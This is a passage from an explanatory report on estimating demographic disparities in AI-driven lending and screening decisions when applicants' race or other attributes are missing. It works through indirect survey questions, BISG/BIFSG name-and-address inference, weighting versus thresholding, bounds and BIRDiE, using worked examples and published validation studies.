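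### How these errors change a disparity

An estimate of a group's size can be biased even when the estimated disparity is not. In the 10,000-applicant example, 2,000 people belong to group B and the true gap in approval rates is 20 points. Suppose all applicants answer a randomized question with a truth probability of 0.75, or the equivalent crosswise question. If approved and denied applicants make each mistake at the same rate, the average results are as follows.

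| What goes wrong | Estimated size of group B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 20.0 points |
| 20% of all applicants answer at random | 2,600 | 13.3 points |
| 30% of group B always report A | 1,100 | 18.0 points |
| 10% of group A always report A | 1,600 | 25.0 points |

Random answers add a mix of approved and denied applicants to both groups, so the groups look more alike. When members of group B hide their membership, the estimate of the group's size is badly wrong, but the approval gap changes little because approved and denied members hide equally often. When members of group A refuse to report B, the formula subtracts too many people from B. Most members of A are approved, so B's approval rate looks lower than it is.

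An anchor question could correct the second row of the table. But denied applicants may answer less carefully than approved ones. If so, the auditor would need to estimate carelessness separately for each group, which would add noise.

### The meta-analyses

Many more studies compare indirect questions with direct ones, and reviews that pool them are more favourable. The best-known review of randomized response, by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues in 2005, covered studies from 1965 to 2000, mostly done in person or on paper. According to Höglinger and Jann, it found that randomized response gave more valid results than direct questions on average, but results varied widely. Only six of the published studies had checked individual answers on sensitive topics. Höglinger and Jann add that newer studies of online surveys, which are closer to how a lender would ask, have mostly been discouraging.

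Reviews of list experiments by Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) and Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021) also favour the indirect method on average. Blair and colleagues found that direct and list estimates usually differed by less than 10 percentage points, and by almost nothing on some topics. List estimates are so imprecise that a direct estimate with a small bias will often be closer to the truth.

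In *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021) reviewed 45 studies of the crosswise design, only one of which had checked individual answers. They pooled 89 comparisons with direct questions and found that crosswise estimates were 0.49 higher on a probit scale, which would raise a direct estimate of 10% to about 21%. They concluded that the crosswise design outperforms direct questions, especially on more sensitive topics.

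Random ticking could produce the same results. If 29% of respondents ticked at random, an estimate of 10% would also rise to 21%. Sagoe and colleagues measured sensitivity by how far the direct estimate was from 50%. Random ticking has no effect on an estimate of 50%, but it moves other estimates more the further they are from 50%, even if nobody is embarrassed.

Schnell and Thomas (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, found a smaller average difference of 4.9 points across 141 questions. The difference was larger among highly educated groups, such as students, than in the general population. Students would probably follow the instructions better, so this is some evidence that random ticking doesn't explain the whole difference. But it also suggests that the method may do little to get truer answers from an ordinary lender's customers.

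The design still has defenders. In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) told some of 1,946 students to fake their answers to look good. This badly distorted the direct answers but not the crosswise ones. That resistance to faking is useful if people want to lie, but random answers wouldn't change either. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) addresses this objection, arguing that the design's success is not just an artefact of random answers. Sagoe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which detailed instructions reduced false admissions among highly educated people.

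### Sexual orientation

In *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated* (2017), Coffman, Coffman and Ericson surveyed Americans online to test a list experiment on sexual orientation, an attribute that an AI audit might need. When asked directly, 11% said they were not heterosexual, but the list experiment put the figure at 19%. Similarly, 17% said directly that they had had a sexual experience with someone of the same sex, while the list experiment estimated 27%.

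No records could show which figures were right, so this is another "more is better" comparison. It is still a fairly good one, because the study also included eight harmless items, and the list made no significant difference for seven of them. If lists inflated every answer, more of the harmless items should have shown an increase. The participants were not a representative sample of Americans, so 19% is not an estimate for the whole country.

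If the list was right, about two in five non-heterosexual participants would have described themselves as heterosexual on an ordinary form. An auditor relying on that form would compare openly non-heterosexual people with a group that included many who had not disclosed their orientation. The measured disparity would be wrong if non-heterosexual people who disclosed and those who did not had different chances of approval.

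### Does this apply to people who decline to state their race?

Indirect questions are meant to stop people from lying, but few people seem to lie about their race, judging by the mail experiment on stigma. For race, indirect questions could therefore help mostly by getting answers from people who would otherwise leave the question blank.

Indirect questions could still produce errors when nobody is ashamed of the answer. *Non-Compliance with Indirect Questioning Techniques* (Krause and Wahl, 2022) tested randomized response, the crosswise design and a variant of it on 1,277 students with a nonsensitive question, and still found substantial problems with how well people followed the instructions. An auditor who asks about race indirectly could therefore replace nearly accurate answers with inaccurate ones. Disability and sexual orientation are better candidates for indirect questions, since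 more people may want to hide their answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether indirect questions reduce blanks. In Mississippi, the share of people who gave no answer was about a third lower with randomized response than with the direct question. With the same reduction, about 1,100 of the 1,600 applicants who declined in the example would still be missing. That may be optimistic, because most of the Mississippi voters who didn't answer the direct question said "don't know", and only 2.3% refused outright. With randomized response, 13.3% gave no answer, and all of them refused. Sagoe and colleagues cite studies in which the crosswise method reduced blanks and others in which it increased them.

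None of these studies tested an indirect question on people who had just declined to state their race or another demographic attribute. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' pretest, people skipped indirect questions about politics more often if they had already been asked the direct one. This is a warning sign for the plan to ask everyone directly and offer a spinner only to those who decline. Asking a random group of applicants the indirect question first might work better, but the lender would lose precision on people who would have answered directly anyway.

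Even with a high response rate, the lender would still need to know whether the decliners had followed the instructions, and whether approved and denied decliners had followed them equally well. It could test this on people whose race it already knows from another source, such as mortgage customers who stated their race on an earlier application but left it blank on a later one.

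## How race is inferred from names and addresses, and when the estimate is biased

Applicants who decline to state their race usually still give their name and address, and in the United States both are related to race. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), more than 98% of people with the surname Xiong are Asian, more than 96% with the surname Barajas are Hispanic, almost 98% with the surname Yoder are white and more than 87% with the surname Washington are Black. Addresses are informative because many neighbourhoods are segregated.

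Health researchers combined surnames and addresses in a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) found that citations to it more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. BISG gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group, and the auditor uses these probabilities to estimate the disparity between groups. That estimate can be badly wrong even when the probabilities are right.

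### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who shares the person's surname, then updates it using the address. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′, s),

where the sum runs over all races. The census surname table gives the first factor, P(r | s). No table gives P(g | r, s), which might be the share of all Black people named Washington who live in one particular census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people. BISG uses P(g | r) instead, the share of all Black people who live there, which comes from ordinary census counts. This substitution is valid if surname and location are independent within each race.

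Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with that surname lives in a tract with 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. The weight for Black is 0.40 × 0.0002 = 0.00008, and the weight for white is 0.60 × 0.00005 = 0.00003. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.00008 / 0.00011, or 73%.

The combined estimate is higher than the surname alone suggests, even though the tract may not be mostly Black. If white people outnumber Black people five to one nationally, this tract is 44% Black. The surname's 40% and the tract's 44% are both far above the national share of 17%, so each makes it more likely that the person is Black, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone. Multiplying the surname percentages by the tract percentages would give only 35%, because this counts the national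 make-up twice.

The independence assumption is never exactly true. Relatives with the same surname often live near each other, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The assumption is also inexact because racial categories are broad. McCartan and colleagues give the example of an Asian person named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

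The estimate can also be biased when the census tables don't match the people being audited. The census undercounts minority groups, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) warns that the resulting errors in BISG are strongly correlated with race. Loan applicants also differ from the national population. If an auditor knows the overall racial make-up of the applicants, McCartan and colleagues recommend using it instead of the national figures.

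### First names, unlisted names and empty blocks

Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies each race's weight by one more factor, the share of that race with the person's first name. If the applicant's first name is three times as common among Black people as among white people, the odds of being Black rise from 2.67 to 8, and the probability from 73% to 89%. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) notes that first names are especially useful for distinguishing Black and white Americans, who often share surnames but have more distinctive first names. BIFSG also adds the assumption that, within each race, first names are independent of surname and location.

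Until recently, researchers had to take first-name data from sources such as voter files. In April 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau published *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, which gives the racial make-up of 53,615 first names and 156,621 last names. The tables leave out names that occur fewer than 100 times.

About 10% of people have a surname that isn't on the census list. Typical applications of BISG assign these people the racial make-up of the whole country, which isn't based on anything about the individual. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) replaces this default with a prediction from a model trained on the listed surnames.

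BISG also fails when the census counted nobody of a given race in a small area. About 98% of people named Xiong are Asian, but a Xiong who lives on a block with no recorded Asian residents gets a 0% probability of being Asian, because BISG multiplies the 98% by zero. *Addressing Census data problems in race imputation* (Imai, Olivella and Rosenman, 2022) presents a fully Bayesian version that treats the block's true make-up as unknown and the census count as an imperfect measurement of it. A count of zero then makes Asian residents unlikely but not impossible. For example, the model might estimate that the block is 0.5% Asian and 99.5% white. If the country is 6% Asian and 60% white, and the other 2% of people named Xiong are white, this person's probability of being Asian becomes 71%. The paper also adds names from the voter files of six Southern states, which cover many surnames missing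 from the census list.

### Two ways to use the probabilities

The threshold estimator assigns each person to a group if the probability for that group exceeds some cutoff, such as 50% or 80%. It leaves out anyone who doesn't reach the cutoff for any group, then compares the assigned groups as if the labels were real. The weighted estimator counts each person fractionally in every group. Someone with a 73% probability of being Black counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. Group r's estimated approval rate is

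Σ P(r | name, address) × approved / Σ P(r | name, address),

where "approved" is 1 or 0 and both sums run over all applicants.

The CFPB used BISG to support its case against the car lender Ally, which settled for $98 million. Critics argued that the method exaggerated disparities, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) investigates why it might.

The 10,000-applicant example shows how both estimators can fail. Suppose the applicants live in two neighbourhoods, North and South. The auditor knows the exact share of each group in each neighbourhood, but not which group any applicant belongs to.

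| | Group A | Group B | Share in B | A approved | B approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7,200 | 800 | 10% | 82% | 72% | 81% |
| South | 800 | 1,200 | 60% | 62% | 52% | 56% |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 80% | 60% | 76% |

The true gap is still 20 points. Part of it arises because a larger share of group B lives in South, where approval rates are lower for both groups. The rest arises because B's approval rate is 10 points lower than A's within each neighbourhood.

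With a 50% cutoff, the threshold estimator puts everyone in North into group A and everyone in South into group B, which gives a gap of 81 − 56 = 25 points. This is too large. With an 80% cutoff, nobody qualifies for group B, so the gap can't be estimated.

The weighted estimator counts each North applicant as 0.1 of a member of B and each South applicant as 0.6. B's estimated approvals are therefore 0.1 × 6,480 + 0.6 × 1,120 = 1,320 out of 2,000, or 66%. Group A's estimated approval rate is 78.5%, so the estimated gap is 12.5 points, which is too small.

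### Why accurate probabilities give the wrong gap

The probabilities in this example are exactly right for each neighbourhood, since 10% of North and 60% of South belong to group B. But approved and denied applicants from the same neighbourhood get the same probability. In South, B makes up 55.7% of approved applicants and 65.5% of denied ones, so using 60% for both overestimates the group's approvals.

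Chen and colleagues derived the general formula. In a large sample, the error in the weighted estimate of group r's approval rate is

− average of Cov(approved, belongs to r | name, address) / P(r).

The covariance measures whether members of r do better or worse than other people with the same name and address. With two groups, it equals p(1 − p) times the difference between r's approval rate and the other group's, where p is r's share of the people with that name and address. For group B, that is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.10) = −0.009 in North and 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.10) = −0.024 in South. North has 80% of the applicants, so the average is −0.012. Dividing by B's 20% share and changing the sign gives an error of +6 points, so the estimate is 66% instead of 60%. For group A, the error is −1.5 points. The smaller group has the larger error because the covariance is divided by the group's share.

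The weighted estimator is therefore correct only if race is unrelated to approval among people with the same name and address, or if any differences cancel out. It understates the gap if the disadvantaged group is also approved less often than its neighbours, and overstates it if the group is approved more often. Chen and colleagues describe a lender that favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, although that group still has a lower approval rate overall. The true gap is 10 points, but the weighted estimator gives 18.4.

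The threshold estimator gives 46 points for the same lender. Its second source of error is that the people it assigns to a group are not typical of that group. The members of B who are labelled correctly live where B is common. Those areas tend to be poorer, so B's approval rate looks too low. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Each group makes up 70% of one neighbourhood and 30% of the other, so the true gap is 40 points. The threshold estimator gives 100 points, while the weighted estimator gives the correct 40.

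Chen and colleagues estimated race from the census tract alone in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. For both Black and Hispanic applicants, the threshold estimator overstated the gap with white applicants, and the weighted estimator understated it. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The error was smaller at 50% because two opposing errors happened to offset each other, so 50% isn't a safe choice.

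Thresholding can also shrink the estimated gap. If approval depended only on race, at 80% for A and 60% for B, the rates would be 78% in North and 68% in South. The threshold estimate would then be 10 points instead of 20, because each assigned group includes people from both real groups. Xin and colleagues show that the same mixing occurs when an auditor puts inferred race labels into a regression. In a test on car insurance premiums in North Carolina, they found that the estimated disparities could be too small or too large.

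A better predictor reduces these errors but doesn't remove their cause. McCartan and colleagues point out that machine-learning models that predict race from names and places have the same problem.

### Bounds from names and addresses

However many applicants there are, the data don't determine the disparity without an assumption about how race and approval are related among similar people. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, proves this and gives a formula for the smallest and largest disparities that fit the data.

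The formula applies separately to each set of people who share a name and address, or in this example a neighbourhood. In each set, the number of approved members of B can't be more than the number of members or the number of approvals, and it can't be less than the number of members minus the number of denials. In North, 800 people belong to B and the lender denied 1,520 people, so between 0 and 800 members could have been approved. In South, 1,200 people belong to B, and the lender approved 1,120 people and denied 880, so between 320 and 1,120 members could have been approved.

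Combining the two neighbourhoods gives group B an approval rate between 16% and 96%, so the gap could range from 75 points in favour of A to 25 points in favour of B. The disclosed labels in the original example gave much narrower bounds, 0.8 to 44.5 points. If 84% of applicants have stated their group, an auditor would learn far less by ignoring their answers and relying on neighbourhoods alone.

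Kallus and colleagues got similarly wide bounds from real mortgage data, using county and income to estimate race in a sample of 14,903 applications. The bounds always contained the true gap, but they also contained zero, so they couldn't show which group had the higher approval rate. Adding the assumption that the relationship changes smoothly with income helped only a little.

In their second case, they studied an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and estimated race from genetic variants related to both race and the dose a patient needs. The bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose correctly for Asian patients than for others. Bounds become narrow when the available data predict either race or the outcome well, and shrink to a single number when the prediction is perfect, but few lenders have data as informative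 as these genetic variants.

### Comparing surnames within a neighbourhood

McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), produces a single estimate by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and place who share any other characteristics in the model. For example, it assumes that white neighbours named Smith and Thomas have the same approval rate. Race itself can affect the outcome in any way, whereas the weighted estimator requires Black and white neighbours named Smith to have the same approval rate.

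Under this assumption, the approval rate for a surname in a given place is a mixture of the racial groups' approval rates there:

P(approved | surname, place) = Σ P(approved | race, place) × P(race | surname, place).

The auditor observes the approval rate for each surname, and BISG estimates the share of people with that surname who belong to each race. Each surname therefore gives one equation in the unknown approval rates by race. There are far more surnames than races, so the auditor can usually solve for those rates.

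Suppose half of South's applicants have a surname whose holders there are 90% B, and the other half have one whose holders are 30% B. Their approval rates are 53% and 59%. Approval falls by 6 points when the share of B rises by 60 points, so it would fall by 10 points between a group that is all A and one that is all B. This gives approval rates of 62% for A and 52% for B, which are the true rates. The same calculation in North gives 82% for A and 72% for B, and combining the neighbourhoods recovers the full gap of 20 points.

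The auditor has to make this comparison within a neighbourhood. If the auditor compared North with South instead, group membership would differ by 50 points and approval by 25, so the estimated gap would be 50 points. When location causes this kind of problem, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) proposes estimating race from surnames alone, though this makes the result noisier.

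Real neighbourhoods may have only a few applicants of some races, so one version of BIRDiE pools information across places. It starts with the BISG probabilities, then alternates between estimating approval rates by race and using each person's outcome to update the probabilities. South's applicants start with an average 60% probability of belonging to B, which falls to 55.7% for those approved and rises to 65.5% for those denied. The weighted estimator gives the right answer with these updated probabilities.

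In a test on North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register, BIRDiE came much closer than weighting to the true Black-white gap in Democratic registration. The true gap was 54.6 points, BIRDiE's estimate was 48.5 and the weighted estimate was 24.1. McCartan and colleagues then applied BIRDiE to 17.1 million US tax returns, which don't record race, and estimated that 10.6% of white filers and 6.5% of Black filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction.

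The method needs more data than self-reports do to reach the same precision. With South's 2,000 applicants, the estimated 10-point gap would have a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 2.2 if everyone had stated their group. McCartan and colleagues consider small violations of the assumptions a bigger concern than sampling error when datasets are very large.

### Does the AI system read names?

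BIRDiE's assumption can fail even when an algorithm doesn't use names, although Imai's talk on the research by McCartan and colleagues lists such algorithms among the cases where it holds. Suppose a lending model uses only income. Surnames can still be related to income within a racial group. Asian applicants named Gupta probably have Indian ancestry and, on average, higher incomes than other Asian applicants. The model would then approve them more often, which would violate the assumption.

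This seems to have happened in Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez's test on small-business loans. BIRDiE closely matched the true gaps between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers but was less accurate in comparisons involving Asian borrowers. They attribute this to differences by country of origin. First names may also bias the estimates, because parents' choice of name can be related to their social class.

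An auditor can partly check for these problems. In South, a third surname that is 60% B should have an approval rate of about 56%, and a very different rate would suggest that something other than race links surnames to approval. McCartan and colleagues sorted North Carolina surnames into nine groups by origin and found small but statistically significant links to party registration after accounting for race and location. Adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by only 1 point on average. This check can't detect an effect that exactly follows the racial make-up of surnames, since it would look the same as an effect of race.

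The assumption is much less plausible for a system that reads names, such as a language model that screens whole résumés. Suppose a system in South cuts the approval rate by 3 points for everyone with the 90% B surname, whatever their group. Approval for that surname falls from 53% to 50%, and BIRDiE estimates a gap of 15 points in South. The true gap is 11.9 points, because some members of A have the surname and some members of B don't.

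The weighted estimator would be right if the system used only the name and address. McCartan and colleagues say it also works for other systems if the race probabilities account for everything the system uses. An auditor could in principle do this, since an AI system's inputs are easier to list than a manager's reasons. But the auditor would need to know the racial make-up of people with each combination of name, address, work history and other inputs, which no census table contains. The bank that knew its applicants' savings but not how savings varied by ethnicity had the same problem.

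For a résumé screener, neither estimator has a sound basis. The auditor could rerun the system with the names removed, which isn't possible with a manager's past decisions, and use BIRDiE on the new results. That would estimate the disparity that remains without names, if surnames don't predict the rest of the résumé among applicants of the same race. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show how much the names affect them.

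### When the missing labels are refusals

BISG probabilities describe everyone with a given surname and address. People who decline to state their race are a selected part of that population. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities should be

P(r | s, g, declined) ∝ P(r | s, g) × P(declined | r, s, g).

The last factor can be ignored only if people with the same surname and address are equally likely to decline, whatever their race. The proof by Kallus and colleagues holds even if the mix of names and addresses differs between the audited applicants and the reference data. But the racial make-up for each name and address must be the same in both groups, and refusals can make it differ.

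It does so in the 10,000-applicant example, where members of group B decline four times as often as members of A. Suppose that approved and denied members of each group decline at the same rates in both neighbourhoods as they do overall.

| | Declined | Actually in B | Share in B | BISG share | BISG estimate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,064 | 344 | 32% | 10% | 106 |
| South | 536 | 456 | 85% | 60% | 322 |
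| Total | 1,600 | 800 | 50% | 27% | 428 |

BISG identifies barely half of the members of B who declined to state their race. If the auditor keeps the disclosed labels and uses BISG probabilities for the decliners, the estimated gap is 24.4 points, which is closer to the true gap of 20 than the 30 from complete-case analysis but still too high. With a different pattern of refusal, the estimate could just as easily have been too low.

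Researchers use BISG for people who decline to state their race. *Life Expectancy Trends Among Integrated Health Care System Enrollees, 2014–2017* applied it to health-plan members who had declined, and the analysis of skipped race questions in the Medicare surveys took a similar approach.

The usual tests compare the probabilities with self-reported race, so they can't measure accuracy for people who declined to state it. McCartan and colleagues removed North Carolina voters without a recorded race, and Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez kept only borrowers who had stated theirs. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by applying BISG to all applicants, not just those who declined. The probabilities then need to be accurate for applicants in general, which is more plausible, but the estimated gap still depends on the assumptions of the weighted estimator or BIRDiE. An auditor can also make corrections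 using the disclosed labels.

### Attributes without a usable proxy

BISG is more accurate for some racial groups than for others. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* left out its results for Native American and multiracial workers because earlier studies had found BISG less reliable for them. The method also can't separate groups that the census tables combine, such as Asian Americans of Indian and Vietnamese descent.

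Other attributes often lack an equivalent of the surname table. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers race, Hispanic origin and, for first names, sex. A first name can suggest someone's sex, but not whether they are transgender. Some names suggest a religion, but the US census doesn't ask about religion, so an auditor would need another source linking names to religion.

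Names and addresses provide no usable proxy for sexual orientation or disability. An auditor could look up the local disability rate, but it would be nearly the same for most applicants. If every applicant is assigned a 12% probability of having a disability, the weighted estimate of the gap in approval rates between disabled and non-disabled people is zero, even if the system rejects every disabled applicant.

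## Testing inferred race against self-reports

A few datasets contain people's names, addresses, and self-reported race. Researchers can infer race from the names and addresses, then compare the disparity calculated from inferred race with the one from self-reports.

### Seven methods on the same loans

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tested inferred race against self-reports using 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, the pandemic scheme that Garcia and Darity studied in Durham. The only other public US datasets with the information needed for this test are six states' voter files. Several inference methods were trained on those files, so testing on them would overstate the methods' accuracy.

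They compared seven methods:

- surname alone, using the census table
- zip code alone, using the racial make-up of the area
- BISG
- BIFSG
- the Zest Race Predictor, a machine-learning model trained on voter files from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina
- NamePrism, which learned from 74 million names in email and Twitter data, sorts names into 39 nationality groups and then converts these to US racial categories
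- BIRDiE, which estimates disparities without labelling individuals

For every method except BIRDiE, they assigned each business owner to the most probable group, so their results apply to assigned labels. The weighted estimator could have done better or worse.

The first test checked each group's labels using precision, the share of people given the label who belong to the group, and recall, the share of the group's members who get the label. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The second test compared each group's estimated share of borrowers with its true share. The third measured disparities in who borrowed from a financial-technology ("fintech") lender instead of a traditional one. Using self-reported race, 8.8% of white owners did so, compared with 26.5% of Hispanic, 30.2% of Asian and 37.5% of Black owners.

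BIFSG had the best F1 score overall, but it was the least accurate of the seven methods for two of the six disparities.

| Groups compared | Gap from self-reports | Most accurate method | BIFSG's rank | BIRDiE's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 28.6 points | BIRDiE | 3 | 1 |
| Asian and white | 21.4 points | BIFSG | 1 | 4 |
| Hispanic and white | 17.6 points | Zip code alone | 7 | 2 |
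| Black and Hispanic | 11.0 points | NamePrism | 7 | 2 |
| Black and Asian | 7.3 points | NamePrism | 5 | 4 |
| Asian and Hispanic | 3.7 points | Surname alone | 6 | 4 |

BIFSG overstated the Hispanic-white gap by more than 40%, and NamePrism understated it by about 30%. BIFSG also reversed the direction of the Black-Hispanic gap, and BISG, BIFSG and the Zest Race Predictor reversed the direction of the Asian-Hispanic gap.

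How accurately a method identified owners' race had little to do with how accurately it estimated disparities. Zip code alone was the worst way to identify Hispanic owners, yet it gave the most accurate estimate of the Hispanic-white gap. NamePrism estimated that 83% of borrowers were white and 3% were Black, when the true figures were 56% and 24%, but it still came closest on two of the three gaps involving Black owners. These estimates were probably close only because errors happened to cancel for this outcome, so they aren't a good reason for an auditor to choose NamePrism.

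BIRDiE did best on the Black-white gap and came within a few points on the Hispanic-white and Black-Hispanic gaps. It was less reliable for gaps involving Asian owners, probably because their surnames also reflect country of origin. BISG and BIFSG were both more accurate on the Asian-white gap.

### How wrong labels mix the groups

A confusion matrix helps explain these errors by counting how many members of each real group receive each label. Suppose a method correctly labels 90% of group A and 70% of group B in the 10,000-applicant example.

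| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Really in A | 7,200 | 800 |
| Really in B | 600 | 1,400 |

The method is right for 86% of applicants, but 800 of the 2,200 people labelled B, or 36%, are actually in group A. If the errors are unrelated to approval within each group, the approval rate is (1,400 × 60% + 800 × 80%) / 2,200 = 67.3% for people labelled B and 78.5% for people labelled A. The measured gap is therefore 11.2 points, little more than half the true gap of 20 points.

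With two groups and errors of this kind, the rule is

measured gap = true gap × [P(in B | labelled B) − P(in B | labelled A)].

Here the bracket is 0.636 − 0.077 = 0.56. It can't exceed 1, so this kind of error can never enlarge the gap.

Xin and colleagues derive the result for any number of groups. In a regression that uses inferred labels, each label's coefficient is an average of the real groups' effects, weighted by how many members of each group received that label. They prove that the overall variation between groups shrinks if the errors balance, for example when as many white people are mislabelled as Black as Black people are mislabelled as white.

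A gap between two groups can still change direction when members of a third group are mislabelled as belonging to them. In the loan data, Asian owners used fintech lenders slightly more than Hispanic owners, by 3.7 percentage points, and white owners used them much less than either. If 30% of the people labelled Asian and 10% of those labelled Hispanic were really white, the measured rates would be 23.8% and 24.7%, reversing the gap. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez don't report whether this happened.

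### When the errors follow the neighbourhood

Mixing can't easily explain why BIFSG overstated the Hispanic-white gap. For the measured gap to be at least 40% too large, the fintech rate among people labelled Hispanic would have to be about 33.5% or more. Hispanic owners' true rate was 26.5%, and only Black and Asian owners had higher rates. Even if all the mislabelled people were Black, they would have to make up nearly two thirds of everyone labelled Hispanic. It is much more likely that the errors were related to the choice of lender.

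The same confusion matrix can produce a very different gap when errors are related to the outcome. Suppose the 600 members of B labelled A live in richer, mostly A neighbourhoods, and the model approves 80% of them. The 800 members of A labelled B live in poorer, mostly B neighbourhoods, and the model approves half of them. To keep the groups' true approval rates at 80% and 60%, it must approve 6,000 of the 7,200 correctly labelled members of A and 720 of the 1,400 correctly labelled members of B. The measured rates are then 83.1% and 50.9%, a gap of 32.2 points instead of 11.2. An auditor therefore can't determine from a vendor's accuracy figures, even a full confusion matrix, whether a measured gap is too large or too small.

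Xin and colleagues separated the two effects using 1.85 million North Carolina voters in 100 ZIP codes. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium quoted in their ZIP code for a driver of the same age and gender with a clean driving record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. Premiums could therefore differ by race only through location, age and gender.

They first compared premiums by self-reported race. To isolate the effect of mixing racial groups, they then replaced each person's premium with the average for their self-reported group and compared these averages by BIFSG label. Finally, they compared the actual premiums by BIFSG label.

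| Extra premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | BIFSG labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mixing the two groups would by itself have shrunk the measured Black-white gap by about a third, because 22% of the people BIFSG labelled Black were white and 11% of those it labelled white were Black. Instead, using the BIFSG labels overstated the gap by 29%.

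BIFSG tends to assign people to whichever group is common in their area. For every 1,000 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the state average, BIFSG labelled about 1,220 more people as Black. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but its results match its voter counts only with the sign used here.) White people in heavily Black ZIP codes are therefore more likely to be labelled Black, and they pay those areas' higher premiums.

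Adjusting for neighbourhood did not fully fix this. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Hispanic and Asian gaps from BIFSG were within 6 cents of those from self-reports. The Black-white gap was still 31% too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

Weighting might have worked better here than assigning labels, because these premiums depend only on location, age and gender. People of different races with the same name and ZIP code should therefore have similar premiums, which the weighted estimator requires.

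### Can inferred race at least show the direction?

In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) studied Uber users who had agreed to share their self-reported demographics for research. According to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), they found that using inferred race sometimes greatly overestimated and sometimes greatly underestimated racial disparities, but could still help detect their direction. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez contrast their reversed gaps with this finding.

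The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. All the reversals that Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez describe occurred in comparisons between two minority groups, where the true gaps were 11.0 and 3.7 points. They report no reversals in comparisons with white owners, where the true gaps were at least 17.6 points. Researchers who compare minority groups only with white people, or who measure only large gaps, could easily conclude that inferred race reliably shows the direction of a gap.

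Inferred race labels depend partly on location, so their errors distort measures of bias more when the outcome also varies by location in ways unrelated to race. This distortion may differ between ride-hailing and borrowing, or between two products from the same company.

An auditor could reasonably take a large gap between a minority group and white applicants as evidence of which group fares better, especially if several methods agree. But agreement is limited evidence, because most of these methods infer race from the same names and places and can all make the same mistake. For example, BISG, BIFSG and the Zest Race Predictor all got the direction of the Asian-Hispanic gap wrong.

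### When the self-reports are incomplete

In these studies, self-reports are the standard, and any difference from them counts as an error in the inferred labels. That is harder to justify when many self-reports are missing. Yee, Hoopes and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of missingness in self-reported data for estimating racial and ethnic disparities*, compared self-reports with inferred labels using 2017 data from Oregon's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. They calculated Black-white, Hispanic-white and Asian-white disparities in 22 measures of the quality and use of care.

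| | Insurance claims | Clinical records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race missing | 42.5% | 4.9% |
| BISG estimate missing | Less than 1% | Less than 1% |
| Disparities from BISG and self-reports | Substantially different in almost half of the measures | Statistically similar in all measures |

In the claims data, BISG generally gave larger Black-white disparities than self-reports did. Yee and colleagues suggest that the true disparities may be larger than incomplete self-reports indicate. The clinical records support this, since BISG and self-reports gave similar results when few self-reports were missing. If BISG always inflated Black-white disparities, it should have done so in the clinical records too.

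But the claims and the clinical records cover different sets of patients, and BISG's errors could be worse in one set. "Statistically similar" may also mean only that the data were too noisy to reveal a difference. In North Carolina, BIFSG overstated the Black-white gap even though every voter in the comparison had self-reported their race.

An auditor can separate the explanations by calculating the disparity three ways: from self-reports, from BISG for the same people, and from BISG for everyone. If the first two agree and the third is larger, the people without self-reports probably differ from the rest. If the first two disagree, inference is at least part of the problem. Even when the first two agree, the third could be wrong, since BISG may be less accurate for people who didn't report their race.

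### Asking a language model

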